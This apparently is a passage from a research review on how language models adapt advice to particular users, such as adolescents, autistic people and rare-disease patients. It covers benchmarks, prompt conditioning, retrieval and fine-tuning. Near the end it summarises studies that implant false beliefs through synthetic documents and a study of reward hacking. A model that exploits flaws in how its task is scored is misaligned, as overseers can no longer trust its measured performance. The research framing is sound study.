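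The table shows what share of the items a user had chosen appeared in GPT-3.5's top two picks out of 20.

| Prompt | Films | CDs | Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 0.192 | 0.280 | 0.294 |
| Guidelines without the subtraction | 0.253 | 0.315 | 0.309 |
| Guidelines with the subtraction | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.329 |
| Random guidelines | 0.193 | 0.155 | 0.143 |

The subtraction accounts for roughly 60% of the improvement on films and books, but only a fifth on CDs. The rest comes from a written description of the user's taste. Random guidelines roughly halved the score on CDs and books, so a model that follows guidelines closely will also follow the wrong ones.

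Better guidelines might help much more. In a small test of 100 cases, guidelines written by people improved the top pick by 95.6% on films and 73.1% on CDs, compared with ordinary prompting. But the paper doesn't make clear whether the people who wrote them knew which items the users had chosen.

With the small model Qwen3.5 4B, NPRec was more accurate than two methods that fine-tune the model, but its top picks were more popular than theirs on all three datasets. It did recommend a wider range of obscure items than they did on the CD and book datasets. The popularity comparison doesn't include an unmodified language model, so it doesn't show how much NPRec reduced the model's original bias toward popular items.

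### Correcting a model without retraining it

Fine-tuning a language model to recommend items can strengthen popularity bias, according to the survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), so some remedies change the fine-tuning. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) describes one such remedy, SPRec, which pairs items that users chose with items the model generated and trains the model to favour the users' choices, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The more readily the model generates an item, the more strongly SPRec suppresses it.

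Retraining a large model is expensive. *Towards Fair Large Language Model-based Recommender Systems without Costly Retraining* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents FUDLR, a method that tries to remove the effect of biased training examples from a model that has already been trained. FUDLR estimates how much each example contributes to the bias and selects a small set to remove, while trying to preserve accuracy. It then adjusts the model's parameters once to approximate retraining without those examples.

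They tested it on a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. In the table, hit rate is how often the right item appeared in the top five, and long-tail share is the proportion of recommendations that came from the least popular 80% of items.

| Method | Films, hit rate | Films, long-tail share | Games, hit rate | Games, long-tail share | Hours for films |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.20% | 32.6% | 3.04% | 41.6% | 34.8 |
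| Reweighting | 1.80% | 45.3% | 1.35% | 35.3% | 41.0 |
| Re-ranking | 1.02% | 40.8% | 1.56% | 39.2% | 1.1 |
| Reweighting and re-ranking | 0.84% | 50.1% | 1.26% | 40.8% | 41.6 |
| FUDLR | 2.26% | 32.8% | 3.12% | 42.1% | 1.3 |

FUDLR starts from a trained model and took 96% less time than training that model. It preserved accuracy but hardly changed the bias. The long-tail share for films rose by only 0.2 percentage points, and the hit rate rose by the equivalent of three more correct lists out of 5,000. When the researchers set it to optimise only for fairness, the long-tail share rose to 37.0% and the hit rate fell to 1.84%.

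Reweighting changed film recommendations far more, but lost 18% of the hits. On games, it lowered both the hit rate and the share of long-tail items, so it failed to shift recommendations away from popular items.

### What could work for advice

Most of these methods need a record of what each user has chosen. TALL uses it to blend networks, and SPREE uses it to learn how strongly to adjust recommendations. A chatbot may have only one sentence about the user, such as "I am 15". That is enough to identify a group with its own guidance, so a developer could keep separate models or reference material for groups instead of individuals. But a chatbot that picked the wrong group could do harm, much as random guidelines did in NPRec. It would also have to choose the group again for each question, because age boundaries differ between questions.

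Re-ranking could be useful for advice if it ordered recommendations by how well they fit the guideline for the user's group, instead of the user's past choices. A chatbot could draft several recommendations and pick the one that fits the guideline best.

Subtracting popularity is riskier for advice than for films. Advice that suits everyone, such as "some exercise is better than none", would score highly with or without the user's age, so subtracting one score from the other would leave almost nothing. The chatbot might then replace it with advice that is more distinctive but less sound.

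Inverse-propensity weighting assumes that every observation has some chance of appearing in the data. It cannot supply guidance for a rare condition if the training text contains none, and if the text contains only two pages, giving them a large weight would magnify any mistakes in them.

Li's method of favouring poorly served users seems easier to adapt, because developers can measure how well a model serves each group without knowing any user's history. They could ask a model the same questions while posing as a 15-year-old, a 35-year-old and a patient with a rare condition, check the answers against the relevant guidelines, and give more weight in training to the groups with the most errors. Small groups that are already well served, like the children on Last.fm, would need no extra weight.

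## Does telling the model who is asking change the advice?

Adding information to the prompt, which researchers call conditioning, can change a model's answer without retraining. A 15-year-old who asks how much exercise she needs could add information in three ways, each leaving the model less to infer than the one before.

| What she adds | Example | What the model still has to do |
|---|---|---|
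| A fact about herself | "I am 15." | Notice that age matters, recall the youth guidance and apply it |
| An instruction | "Follow the WHO guidance for my age." | Recall the youth guidance and apply it |
| The guideline | "WHO recommends an average of 60 minutes a day at my age." | Apply it |

A developer can add the same things where the user can't see them, or use retrieval, in which a program searches for the guideline and pastes it into the prompt.

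Telling a model who is asking often changes its advice, but sometimes too little and sometimes in a direction the user doesn't want. Models usually follow a guideline in the prompt when they only have to repeat it, but they do much worse when they have to use it in a calculation.

### Stating a medical condition

*Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (In, Kim et al., 2025) found that models often comply with requests that are dangerous for a particular user, even when the prompt describes that user. Its benchmark, U-SafeBench, has 157 user profiles, each consisting of a medical condition or a criminal record. It pairs them with requests that are harmless from most people, and a model passes only if it refuses. For example, someone with anorexia asks how long a person can go without eating, or a pregnant woman tells an AI agent to buy beer.

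On average, the 18 models refused 18.6% of the 1,507 requests. They refused 43.1% of the questions but only 9.9% of the tasks, such as buying a product. Judging by these averages, about three-quarters of the requests were tasks, so the low overall refusal rate mostly reflects how models behave as shopping agents.

| Model | Refused, questions | Refused, tasks | Refused, all | Refused, all, after writing guidelines |
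|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 83.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.2% | 36.0% | 46.2% | 39.7% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 23.3% | 31.9% | 48.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 16.9% | 18.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 65.7% | 0.2% | 17.2% | 19.9% |

The last column shows the results when the model first writes guidelines on what to avoid telling this user, then answers with those guidelines in the prompt. Across the 15 models that can follow such instructions, the average rose from 21.3% to 28.0%, although four models got worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved by almost 20 points and also helped healthy users slightly more often, so the gain didn't come simply from refusing more. Because the method adds no new information, where it helps, the model must already have had relevant information about the condition and failed to use it.

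Refusal is a poor standard for most advice, though. An overweight teenager who asks for a diet plan needs a different plan from the usual one, and a refusal would leave her to find it elsewhere. The scoring gave no separate credit for a helpful answer with a suitable warning, and the researchers cut off every answer after 100 tokens, so a later warning would not have counted.

It is also hard to tell how much the profiles changed the models' behaviour. When the user was a healthy man with no criminal record, the models refused 18.4% of requests, almost the same share. But that figure comes from only 429 requests, which may have included a different mix of questions and tasks.

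### A fuller description of the user

The gains look larger when the scoring rewards better answers as well as refusals. For *Personalized Safety in LLMs*, Wu, Sun and colleagues built PENGUIN, a benchmark of 14,000 scenarios in seven areas, including health, money and relationships. They tested six models with and without ten facts about the user, such as age, job, health and mood. Adding the facts raised the average safety score from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, a gain of 43.2% before rounding.

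Some of that gain may come from tone. The score combines sensitivity to risk, empathy and how well the answer fits the user's circumstances, so a more sympathetic answer could score higher even if its recommendation were the same. Scores for answers to children had a similar weakness.

The choice of questions also made a large gain more likely. *Personalized Safety in LLMs* (2025) took some from Reddit and had GPT-4o write the rest, with instructions to produce questions that seem ordinary but become risky given the user's background. Many everyday questions have the same answer for nearly everyone, and facts about the user would improve those answers less. The invented users were all 18 or older, so that part of the benchmark doesn't cover adolescents.

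People rarely describe themselves this fully. Only about 0.4% of the Reddit posts the researchers collected contained at least seven of the ten facts. Wu and colleagues therefore built a program called RAISE that asks for the most useful ones. For a range of questions, it works out in advance which facts to request and in what order. When a user asks a similar question, it follows that order until it estimates that it has enough information to answer safely. It asked 2.7 questions on average and raised safety scores by up to 31.6%, so a few well-chosen questions can provide much of the benefit of a full profile.

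More facts don't guarantee suitable advice. Five facts closed only part of the safety gap for the highly vulnerable users in the Kempermann experiment.

### When one word changes the advice too much

Autistic people sometimes mention their autism to a chatbot in the hope of better social advice. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) measured how mentioning autism affects the advice. They collected 345,000 responses from six models to questions of the form "Should I do A or B?" Each question related to one of 12 stereotypes about autistic people, such as being introverted or uninterested in romance.

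Mentioning autism significantly changed the advice in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The models more often recommended declining invitations, avoiding confrontation, sticking with familiar things and staying at home instead of going on a date. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed most. It recommended declining a social invitation 15.5% of the time without the disclosure and 74.4% of the time with it. Wohn and colleagues divide the difference between two such rates by the larger one:

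gap = (74.4 − 15.5) / 74.4 = 0.79

The other five models had gaps between 0.41 and 0.53 on these questions. On questions about honesty, meanness and low intelligence, the disclosure made little difference to any model.

The models might have been treating "autistic" as another word for "introverted". To check, the researchers also had users describe themselves as introverted or extroverted, and did the same for the other stereotypes. If the explanation were right, mentioning the trait should change the advice most on the same questions as mentioning autism. This was true for some stereotypes, such as being obsessive, but each model's average correlation was only between 0.01 and 0.33. Stereotyped traits therefore explain only part of the change.

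No guideline tells autistic adults whether to go for drinks after work, so these figures can't show which advice was wrong. Wohn and colleagues asked 11 autistic adults about the differences and got mixed answers. One valued the caution because she didn't want to be "pushed into something that would lead to burnout". Another was furious that a model had advised against asking someone out, and others found such advice infantilising. Some approved of the caution in one situation and objected to it in another. Some also judged the advice less harshly after reading the model's reasons, which suggests that a good explanation can make a stereotyped recommendation more acceptable.

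Most of the autistic participants would still tell a chatbot about their autism. Several preferred to describe a specific trait or need, since two autistic people may want opposite advice about the same party. One suggested asking every question twice, with and without the disclosure, and comparing the answers.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's shift is similar to what happened when researchers asked models for niche films and got ones far more obscure than the user's taste. In both cases the model changed its answer in response to the cue, but the size of the change suited the individual user poorly. A test that checked only whether the answer changed would have counted both as successes.

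### Clues the user didn't mean to give

A model may also respond to who the user seems to be. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) added a new question to the end of each of 8,011 real conversations between people and chatbots. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and salaries. The right answer never depended on the user's identity, and a doctor had confirmed this for the symptom questions.

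Llama 3 and Qwen3 both gave different answers to different groups. In some subjects, their answers to more than half of the questions differed significantly between Black and white users or between women and men. The models were less likely to tell older users than younger ones to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and they recommended lower starting salaries for older users.

A significant difference here means a change in the probability of "yes", which may not change the answer most users see. The average shifts were small. For ethnicity and gender, they were around 0.1 or less in log odds, and a shift of 0.1 moves a 50% chance of "yes" to about 52%. The largest average salary difference was just over $400. The researchers had also picked the medical and legal questions the models were least sure about, where a slight influence is easiest to detect.

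The title attributes the differences to how people talk, but the conversations also differed in content. Some users may have stated their age or ethnicity, and many conversations were about values or controversial subjects. So the study shows that earlier conversation can affect later advice, but it doesn't isolate writing style as the cause.

This kind of inference could help or harm a teenager. If mentioning homework earlier made a model more likely to give her the youth exercise target, she would benefit without having to state her age. But these results show models responding to identity where it should make no difference, and nobody has shown that they reliably adjust their advice when identity is relevant.

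### A label matters more when there is little else

*Sociodemographic Biases in Educational Counselling by Large Language Models* (Adamczyk, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested how the effect of naming a student's group depends on the rest of the prompt. Six models, including GPT-5.2, acted as school counsellors and rated students on scales from 1 to 4. The researchers changed only the label, such as "a low-income student" or "an Asian female student", and compared each rating with the one for "a student". They collected 243,000 responses.

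When descriptions contained little besides the label, the models rated the likely careers of low-income students 0.59 points below the unlabelled student's and those of affluent students 0.39 points above. Across all groups, the average difference, regardless of direction, was 0.19 points when descriptions were vague and 0.07 when they included figures such as grades and attendance. Part of the 0.07 may be chance, because random variation also produces differences in both directions.

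Some of the differences didn't follow familiar prejudices. When a student was described in negative but vague terms, such as "inconsistent and sometimes disengaged", the models gave nearly every labelled group higher ratings than the unlabelled student. They seem to have treated the label as a reason for leniency.

In practice, it helps to give a model specific facts as well as a group label. An autistic user could mention that loud rooms exhaust her, and a teenager who wants a diet plan could add her height, weight and activity level. But details might weaken the label's influence even when it should affect the answer, as being 15 should affect an exercise target. Weakening it does no harm when the label is irrelevant, as a student's family income is to a judgement of her ability. The knowledge-overshadowing experiments suggest that a short cue has less influence in a longer question, so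 a teenager who adds a paragraph about her training schedule may benefit from repeating her age at the end.

### Putting the prescription in the prompt

There is less evidence on telling a model to follow a group's guideline without supplying the text. In Dobrowolski's study of healthy adults, the prompts asked three chatbots for menus that followed Polish nutrition guidelines. The study had no menus from prompts without that instruction, so it cannot show whether the instruction helped.

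A study of a rare disease comes closer to testing the guideline itself. People with phenylketonuria can't properly break down phenylalanine, a part of the protein in ordinary food. A buildup in the blood can cause permanent brain damage, so they must follow a strict diet for life. Kulu, Süzen and colleagues (2026), in *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, asked ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for one-day diet plans for eight invented patients, from infants to pregnant women.

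Each chatbot wrote two plans per patient, 48 in all. One prompt gave basic information about the patient and the disease. The other also gave the patient's prescribed energy, phenylalanine and natural protein, along with instructions about meals. Three specialist dietitians rated the plans without knowing which prompt had produced them.

| | Basic prompt | Detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Dietitians' average rating, out of 5 | 3.20 | 3.34 |
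| Average error in phenylalanine against the prescription | 36.9% | 36.6% |

The dietitians preferred the plans from the detailed prompt by a small but statistically significant margin. Yet those plans came no closer to the prescribed amount of phenylalanine, even though the prompt stated it. A plan can evidently look more professional without being more accurate. The dietitians also disagreed with one another a good deal, so their average rating is a rough guide.

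Of the 48 plans, 36 (75%) contained less phenylalanine than prescribed and 12 contained more. The body needs some phenylalanine, so too little is also harmful. The study allowed no margin, so a plan 1 mg short counted as below target. But the average error of 186 mg a day was large compared with prescriptions of 200 to 750 mg. All six plans for a woman in the first three months of pregnancy exceeded her limit.

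The chatbots had clearly recognised the disease and restricted protein, so these mistakes don't look like a return to ordinary advice. The prescriptions correspond to about 50 mg of phenylalanine per gram of natural protein. At that rate, a normal diet with 60 g of protein would contain about 3,000 mg, several times the highest prescription, whereas most of these plans contained less than prescribed.

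The problem seems to be arithmetic. The chatbots' own phenylalanine totals differed from the researchers' calculations by an average of 144 to 166 mg a day, depending on the chatbot, which is nearly as large as the gap between the plans and the prescription. A chatbot could have used the right target and miscalculated the phenylalanine in the food. The researchers also replaced products unavailable in Turkey with the closest local ones, which may explain some of the error. With only one plan for each combination of patient, chatbot and prompt, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the detailed prompt.

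A program that looks up each food and adds up the totals would probably reduce this kind of error more than adding text about phenylketonuria to the prompt or the training data.

### When the supplied text and the model disagree

A guideline in the prompt may contradict the answer the model would otherwise have given. *ClashEval* (2024) measured which of the two the model follows when only one is right. The first column below is the share of cases in which the model followed correct text over its own wrong answer, and the second is the share in which it followed wrong text over its own correct answer.

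| Model | Followed correct text | Followed wrong text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| Claude Opus | 90.1% | 31.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1% | 40.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 86.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1% | 62.6% |

All five models usually corrected a wrong answer when the prompt contained the right one, which suggests that retrieving the youth guideline could help a chatbot advise a teenager. The models differed far more in how often they accepted wrong information in the prompt, with GPT-4o doing so about twice as often as Claude Opus.

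These models are old, but newer ones also make good use of supplied facts. GPT-5.2, for example, made no errors on the questions about similar scientists once the prompt contained both profiles. But those profiles were always correct and relevant, which a search program can't guarantee.

For an atypical user, the likeliest bad result is a real guideline for the wrong group. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives adolescents the right advice 60% of the time without help. A search program finds the youth guideline with probability r and otherwise returns the adult one. If the search result doesn't depend on whether the model already knew the answer, and the model is always right when both sources are right, GPT-4o's rates give:

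p(right advice) = 0.6 × r + 0.4 × r × 0.903 + 0.6 × (1 − r) × 0.327

When the text was wrong, GPT-4o kept its own correct answer in 32.7% of cases, followed the text in 60.8%, and gave an answer that matched neither in the other 6.5%. If the search finds the youth guideline 80% of the time, the adolescent gets the right advice from GPT-4o 81% of the time. If it finds the guideline only half the time, that falls to 58%, slightly worse than with no search. Searching improves the advice only if it finds the guideline more than about 53% of the time for GPT-4o, or 41% for Claude Opus.

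Search engines may well favour pages for adults, because these pages are more numerous and more widely read. With retrieval, the preference for common advice could then come from the search instead of the model. A developer could avoid this by including the user's age in the search, or by letting the model search only guidelines labelled by group.

Retrieval may also help diagnose rare diseases. Kulu and colleagues cite research by Zelin and co-workers in which it improved on standard ChatGPT, but only with some prompts.

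### What ChatGPT does with a user's age

OpenAI announced in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) that it was starting to estimate which ChatGPT accounts belong to people under 18, so the chatbot no longer has to rely on users mentioning their age. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, the times of day they use ChatGPT and how old the account is. It can classify someone as under 18 even if they gave an adult's date of birth. Adults it misclassifies can verify their age with a selfie or an identity document.

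In the formula for an unknown asker, age prediction shifts weight towards the adolescent group before a teenage user types anything. This helps if the problem is missing information about the user, but much less if the advice the model associates with 15-year-olds is mostly adult advice.

Since August 2026, OpenAI has automatically placed users aged 13 to 17 in a separate version of ChatGPT (*Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI, 2026). Some of the differences affect how ChatGPT answers. If a teenager seems to be trying to get out of an assignment, it can direct her to a study mode that takes her through the problem step by step. It should also avoid using romantic language or encouraging emotional dependence.

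Most of the other protections concern sensitive topics, such as self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sexual content. The help page on age prediction also lists viral challenges and material that promotes extreme beauty standards or unhealthy dieting.

The rules include more than refusals. In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI says teenagers should get "safer alternatives" and encouragement to seek support offline when a conversation becomes risky. It also promises not to condescend to them or treat them as adults. A teenager who asks for a crash diet should therefore get different advice than an adult would.

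But OpenAI doesn't describe any change to its answers on ordinary health questions, such as how much to exercise, whether a BMI is healthy or whether to take aspirin. Its published tests for under-18s cover self-harm, eating disorders, violence, age-restricted goods and sexual content. A model could pass all of them and still give a 15-year-old boy a 1,500 kcal menu, because chicken, salad and eggs don't look like promotion of unhealthy dieting. On this evidence, the under-18 rules change the substance of advice in risky areas and leave everyday recommendations largely to the model.

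The two age categories are also too broad to select the right guideline. Aspirin advice changes at 16 and the BMI charts apply until 20, but ChatGPT removes its teen protections at 18, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The model would still need the user's actual age. There is no equivalent of age prediction for rare conditions, so users have to tell the chatbot about them.

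Anthropic instead bars people under 18 from using Claude and has been working on a way to detect them, according to The Mainstream's *OpenAI updates Model Spec to prioritise teenager safety on ChatGPT*. A teenager the system detects would lose access instead of getting advice suited to her age. One who goes undetected therefore has a reason to hide her age, even though revealing it would let the model give her more suitable advice.

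## Does fine-tuning change the default advice?

Telling a chatbot "I am 15" affects only that conversation. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, changes the model itself, so a developer could use it to make the youth exercise target the default for every 15-year-old who asks. But fine-tuning often changes answers to other questions too, so training a model on guidance for teenagers could also change the answers it gives adults.

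### Four cells to check

A fine-tuned model has to give adolescents the new advice and keep giving adults the old advice. A test of this has to count how often each group gets each kind of advice. The numbers here are invented.

| User | Gets adult advice | Gets youth advice |
|---|---|---|
| Adults, before fine-tuning | 98% | 2% |
| Adults, after fine-tuning | 80% | 20% |
| Adolescents, before fine-tuning | 60% | 40% |
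| Adolescents, after fine-tuning | 10% | 90% |

A developer who tested only adolescents would see correct answers rise from 40% to 90%. A test with equal numbers of adults and adolescents would also show a gain, from 69% to 85%. But if 95% of real users are adults, the share of users who get the right advice falls from 95.1% to 80.5%. Among 1,000 users, 25 more adolescents get the right advice, but 171 fewer adults do.

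Research on knowledge editing, which tries to change particular facts in a model, has names for these requirements. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) defines reliability as giving the new answer to the edited question, generality as giving it when someone rewords the question, and locality as leaving answers to unrelated questions unchanged. Its example of a locality question, the capital of France, would be too easy a test for exercise advice, because the answer most likely to change by mistake is the one to the same question from a 35-year-old.

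Fine-tuning does worsen answers more when the questions are closer to the training data. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes training a model on changed facts, such as a new ruler of the United Kingdom, then testing it on related facts that should stay the same, such as which river flows through London. The model's score on these related facts, called locality, fell from 97.0 to 85.5. Adding 60 related questions per changed fact, with the model's own answers, to the training data raised the score to 90.1. A developer could similarly add adult questions with adult answers, though too many might recreate the imbalance that caused overshadowing in Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuned models.

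The model also has to keep giving the new advice throughout a long conversation, and when users indicate their group only indirectly, such as by saying "I'm in year 10". *SAKE* (2025) cites research in which users could easily get an edited model to express doubt about its new fact, or even go back to the old one.

### Teaching a model new facts

The early results were discouraging. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on questions about people, places and works. They counted a fact as new if the model never gave the right answer in 170 attempts. The model learned new facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions about facts it already knew, and learning them made it worse at other questions. A straight line fitted the results well:

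accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × share of examples known and learned − 8.3 × share of examples new and learned

Suppose half the examples are new. If the model has learned only the known half, the formula predicts an accuracy of about 40.6%. If it then learns the new half, accuracy falls to 36.4%.

Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but by then the model had learned only a small fraction of the new facts. When every example contained a new fact and training continued until the model had learned them all, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the test questions in the category that was originally easiest for it, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

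The most useful training examples were facts the model sometimes got right. After training on them, it correctly answered 69.9% of other questions it had sometimes got right, compared with 60.1% after training on facts it always got right. Youth exercise guidance may well be something current models sometimes get right, since frontier models have stored nearly all the well-documented facts that researchers have tested. Fine-tuning would then only have to make the model use guidance it has already stored, which seems easier than teaching it new facts.

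Later work confirmed the damage but found a way to avoid most of it. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 new ones. Its accuracy on other known facts peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new ones. Without the new facts, there was no such fall. The remedy, called self-distillation, adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier copy of the model:

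loss = error on the training examples + λ × difference from the earlier copy's predictions

λ sets the size of the penalty. With the penalty, accuracy on known facts fell by only about 2 points, and the model learned almost as many new facts as it did without it. Training only the attention layers, the parts of the network that combine information from different words, also protected known facts, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones.

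Kaplan and colleagues also found that forgetting depends on how much the new facts resemble the old. They taught models that invented places were in real countries. Some places were named with random codes and others with pieces of real names, such as "Bergadena". Learning a million new facts lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points when the names were realistic and by no more than 4 when they were codes. With 10,000 facts, the loss grew steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the names became more realistic. They think this happens because a model stores similar subjects in overlapping ways, so learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes its answer for Milan towards Greece.

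If the same pattern holds for exercise advice, the advice to adults would be most at risk of damage, because "How much exercise do I need at 15?" and the same question at 35 differ by a single number. Self-distillation might also help less here. In Kaplan's experiment, the earlier copy of the model couldn't answer the new questions correctly, but it probably didn't strongly favour a wrong answer either. On a teenager's exercise question, it may strongly favour the adult figure, and the penalty would then pull the model back towards that mistake. A developer could avoid this by applying the penalty only to adults' questions.

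### Training on thousands of invented documents

A developer can have one model write thousands of articles, textbook passages and reports that treat a statement as true, then train another model on those instead of on questions and answers. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how thoroughly this method, called synthetic document fine-tuning, changes a model. They chose 24 false statements, ranging from plausible news events to claims that contradict basic science, to see how much plausibility mattered. For each statement, they trained Llama 3.3 on 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Generating the documents cost about $80 per statement.

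One of the false statements was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The table shows several of the tests, with equivalent tests for exercise advice.

| Test | Cake example | Equivalent for a 15-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Practical task | Write code for a smart oven | Write a weekly training plan |
| Indirect consequence | Describe safety rules for a bakery kitchen | Say how much sport a school should timetable |
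| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | Estimate a teenager's active hours in a year |
| Challenge | Tell the model that its training included something false | Tell it that a coach recommends 150 minutes a week |
| Debate | Have another model argue against it for four turns | Keep questioning the youth target in a long conversation |

The trained models used most of the false statements in practical tasks and defended them under pressure. Extra reasoning made little difference. Models given a statement only in their prompt also used it in tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. AlphaEdit, a method that directly edits the parts of a network associated with a fact, did poorly on nearly every test.

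The method worked least well on statements that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the model gave to the false answer before training predicted success well. Youth exercise guidance should therefore be fairly easy to teach, since it is true and doesn't contradict anything basic.

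The number and variety of documents also mattered. The model typically began giving the new answers after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents. Paraphrases of one text were enough for it to answer direct questions, but it needed more varied documents to use the statement in answers to indirect ones. Replacing the people and institutions in the documents with more or less credible ones made no clear difference. In the earlier work on invented biographies, Llama 2 favoured newspapers over novels, but those sources contradicted each other, whereas these documents all agreed.

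The trained models sometimes brought up the new information where it didn't belong. One trained on false claims about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data and putting a special marker before each synthetic document reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. A model trained on exercise advice for adolescents could similarly give that advice to adults. The tests in *Believe It or Not* wouldn't detect this, because they cover facts that are replaced for everybody, while exercise advice needs to change with the user's age.

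Using a new set of documents for every guideline would also mean training the model again each time. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, instead trained one model to treat any statement in a marked part of its prompt as something it already knew. They counted an answer as a success if it used the statement without mentioning the prompt. On simple questions about statements absent from training, the success rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 statements and 86% after 10,000. The 9% figure is misleading for advice, because the original model often used the statement but said where it came from, and a teenager would probably be glad to know that her target came from the WHO.

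The method was weaker than separate training on each statement when users pushed back, but it better preserved the model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, which separate training damaged. The experiments used small models with around 8 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that part of their training rewarded the same behaviour they were measuring.

Training a model to accept a statement doesn't guarantee the intended change in its behaviour, either. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes training Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) as compatible with good behaviour. The documents were meant to stop a model that later learned to exploit such flaws from behaving badly in other ways, but they did not. Reward hacking is very different from exercise advice, but the result is a reason to test the exercise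 plans a chatbot writes as well as the targets it quotes.

### Medical models against the models they came from

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared medical models with the general models they were trained from and found that nearly all the medical language models failed to improve consistently on the originals. One medical model, Meditron, was trained on guidelines from bodies including the CDC and WHO. Developers often compare medical models with unrelated models instead, which doesn't show what the medical training added. Using the same prompt for a medical model and its original could also create apparent gains, since the prompt may suit only the medical model.

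Newer medical models look better. *Medmarks* covers six recent ones and reports gains over their general counterparts on most health datasets. But not every pair is well matched. The medical model Baichuan-M2 won 55.2% of comparisons and its general counterpart won 50.0%, but only the medical model was a reasoning model.

Fine-tuning can improve a model's overall performance while making it worse in some areas. In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on a narrow diagnostic task raised its score on English medical exam questions from 68.5% to 74.0% but lowered its score on Chinese ones from 89.7% to 87.1%. Testing only in English would have missed the loss, just as testing only on adolescents would miss a loss for adults.

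Fine-tuning on more medical data doesn't always improve a model. *3DS* (2024) reports that training on a full set of 1.9 million medical examples caused large drops on three benchmarks, and attributes the drops to noise in public data. Training on examples chosen by how difficult they were for the model produced gains.

The form of the data also matters for guidelines. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on the raw text of clinical guidelines made it worse. *MedGUIDE* (2025) reports better results from training on 55 cancer guidelines written as decision trees, in which each answer about the patient leads to the next question. A tree makes explicit which details change the recommendation, and a model needs to learn that age can be one of them.

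Training on Brazil's official guidelines also made a model more likely to call statements true. *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026) tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on statements about the guidelines, exactly half of which were true. The original model answered "true" 49.9% of the time. After further pretraining on synthetic text about the guidelines, it did so 58.9% of the time. The training was still useful, since the final model beat the frontier models in the comparison. But a model that agrees more readily could seem to have learned youth guidance if every test question were like "Should a 15-year-old average 60 minutes of physical activity a day?", where the correct answer is yes. The test should also include questions where the correct answer is no, such as whether a 35-year-old needs 420 minutes a week.

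### Replacing outdated guidance

A revised guideline poses a similar problem to group-specific guidance, because older advice has had longer to accumulate in the training text. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) updated a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with current US cancer guidelines. They found recommendations that the model rejected, prompted it for alternatives, and created training questions about the differences.

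In the most successful format, the model had to match each of several patients with the right answer from a shared list. The table shows how often updated models correctly staged a cancer, or identified how far it had spread, on 1,992 cases. HealthBench Professional, the version with clinicians' questions, shows whether the update damaged other abilities.

| Method | Correct stage | HealthBench Professional |
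|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 0.247 |
| Fine-tuning, several patients with shared answers | 64.8% | 0.263 |
| Fine-tuning, three other formats | 61.5–62.7% | 0.237–0.253 |
| Retrieval, two methods | 59.6–60.0% | 0.177–0.195 |
| Knowledge editing, two methods | 57.9–63.8% | 0.087–0.099 |

Fine-tuning worked better than retrieval or editing here, and the best format did not lower performance on HealthBench Professional. Still, the updated model got more than a third of the cases wrong, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67.3% without any update. Some of the gain seems to be general improvement at staging, because accuracy rose 7.9 points on cases whose rules had changed in at least three successive revisions and 6.3 points on most of the others.

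The shared-answer format would suit advice for different ages. One question could list a 15-year-old, a 35-year-old and a 70-year-old next to several exercise targets, so the model would practise the adult and youth answers together. In Huang's updates, the new rule replaces the old one, so a model can pass the test by forgetting the old rule. But a model that forgot the adult exercise target would give most of its users the wrong advice.

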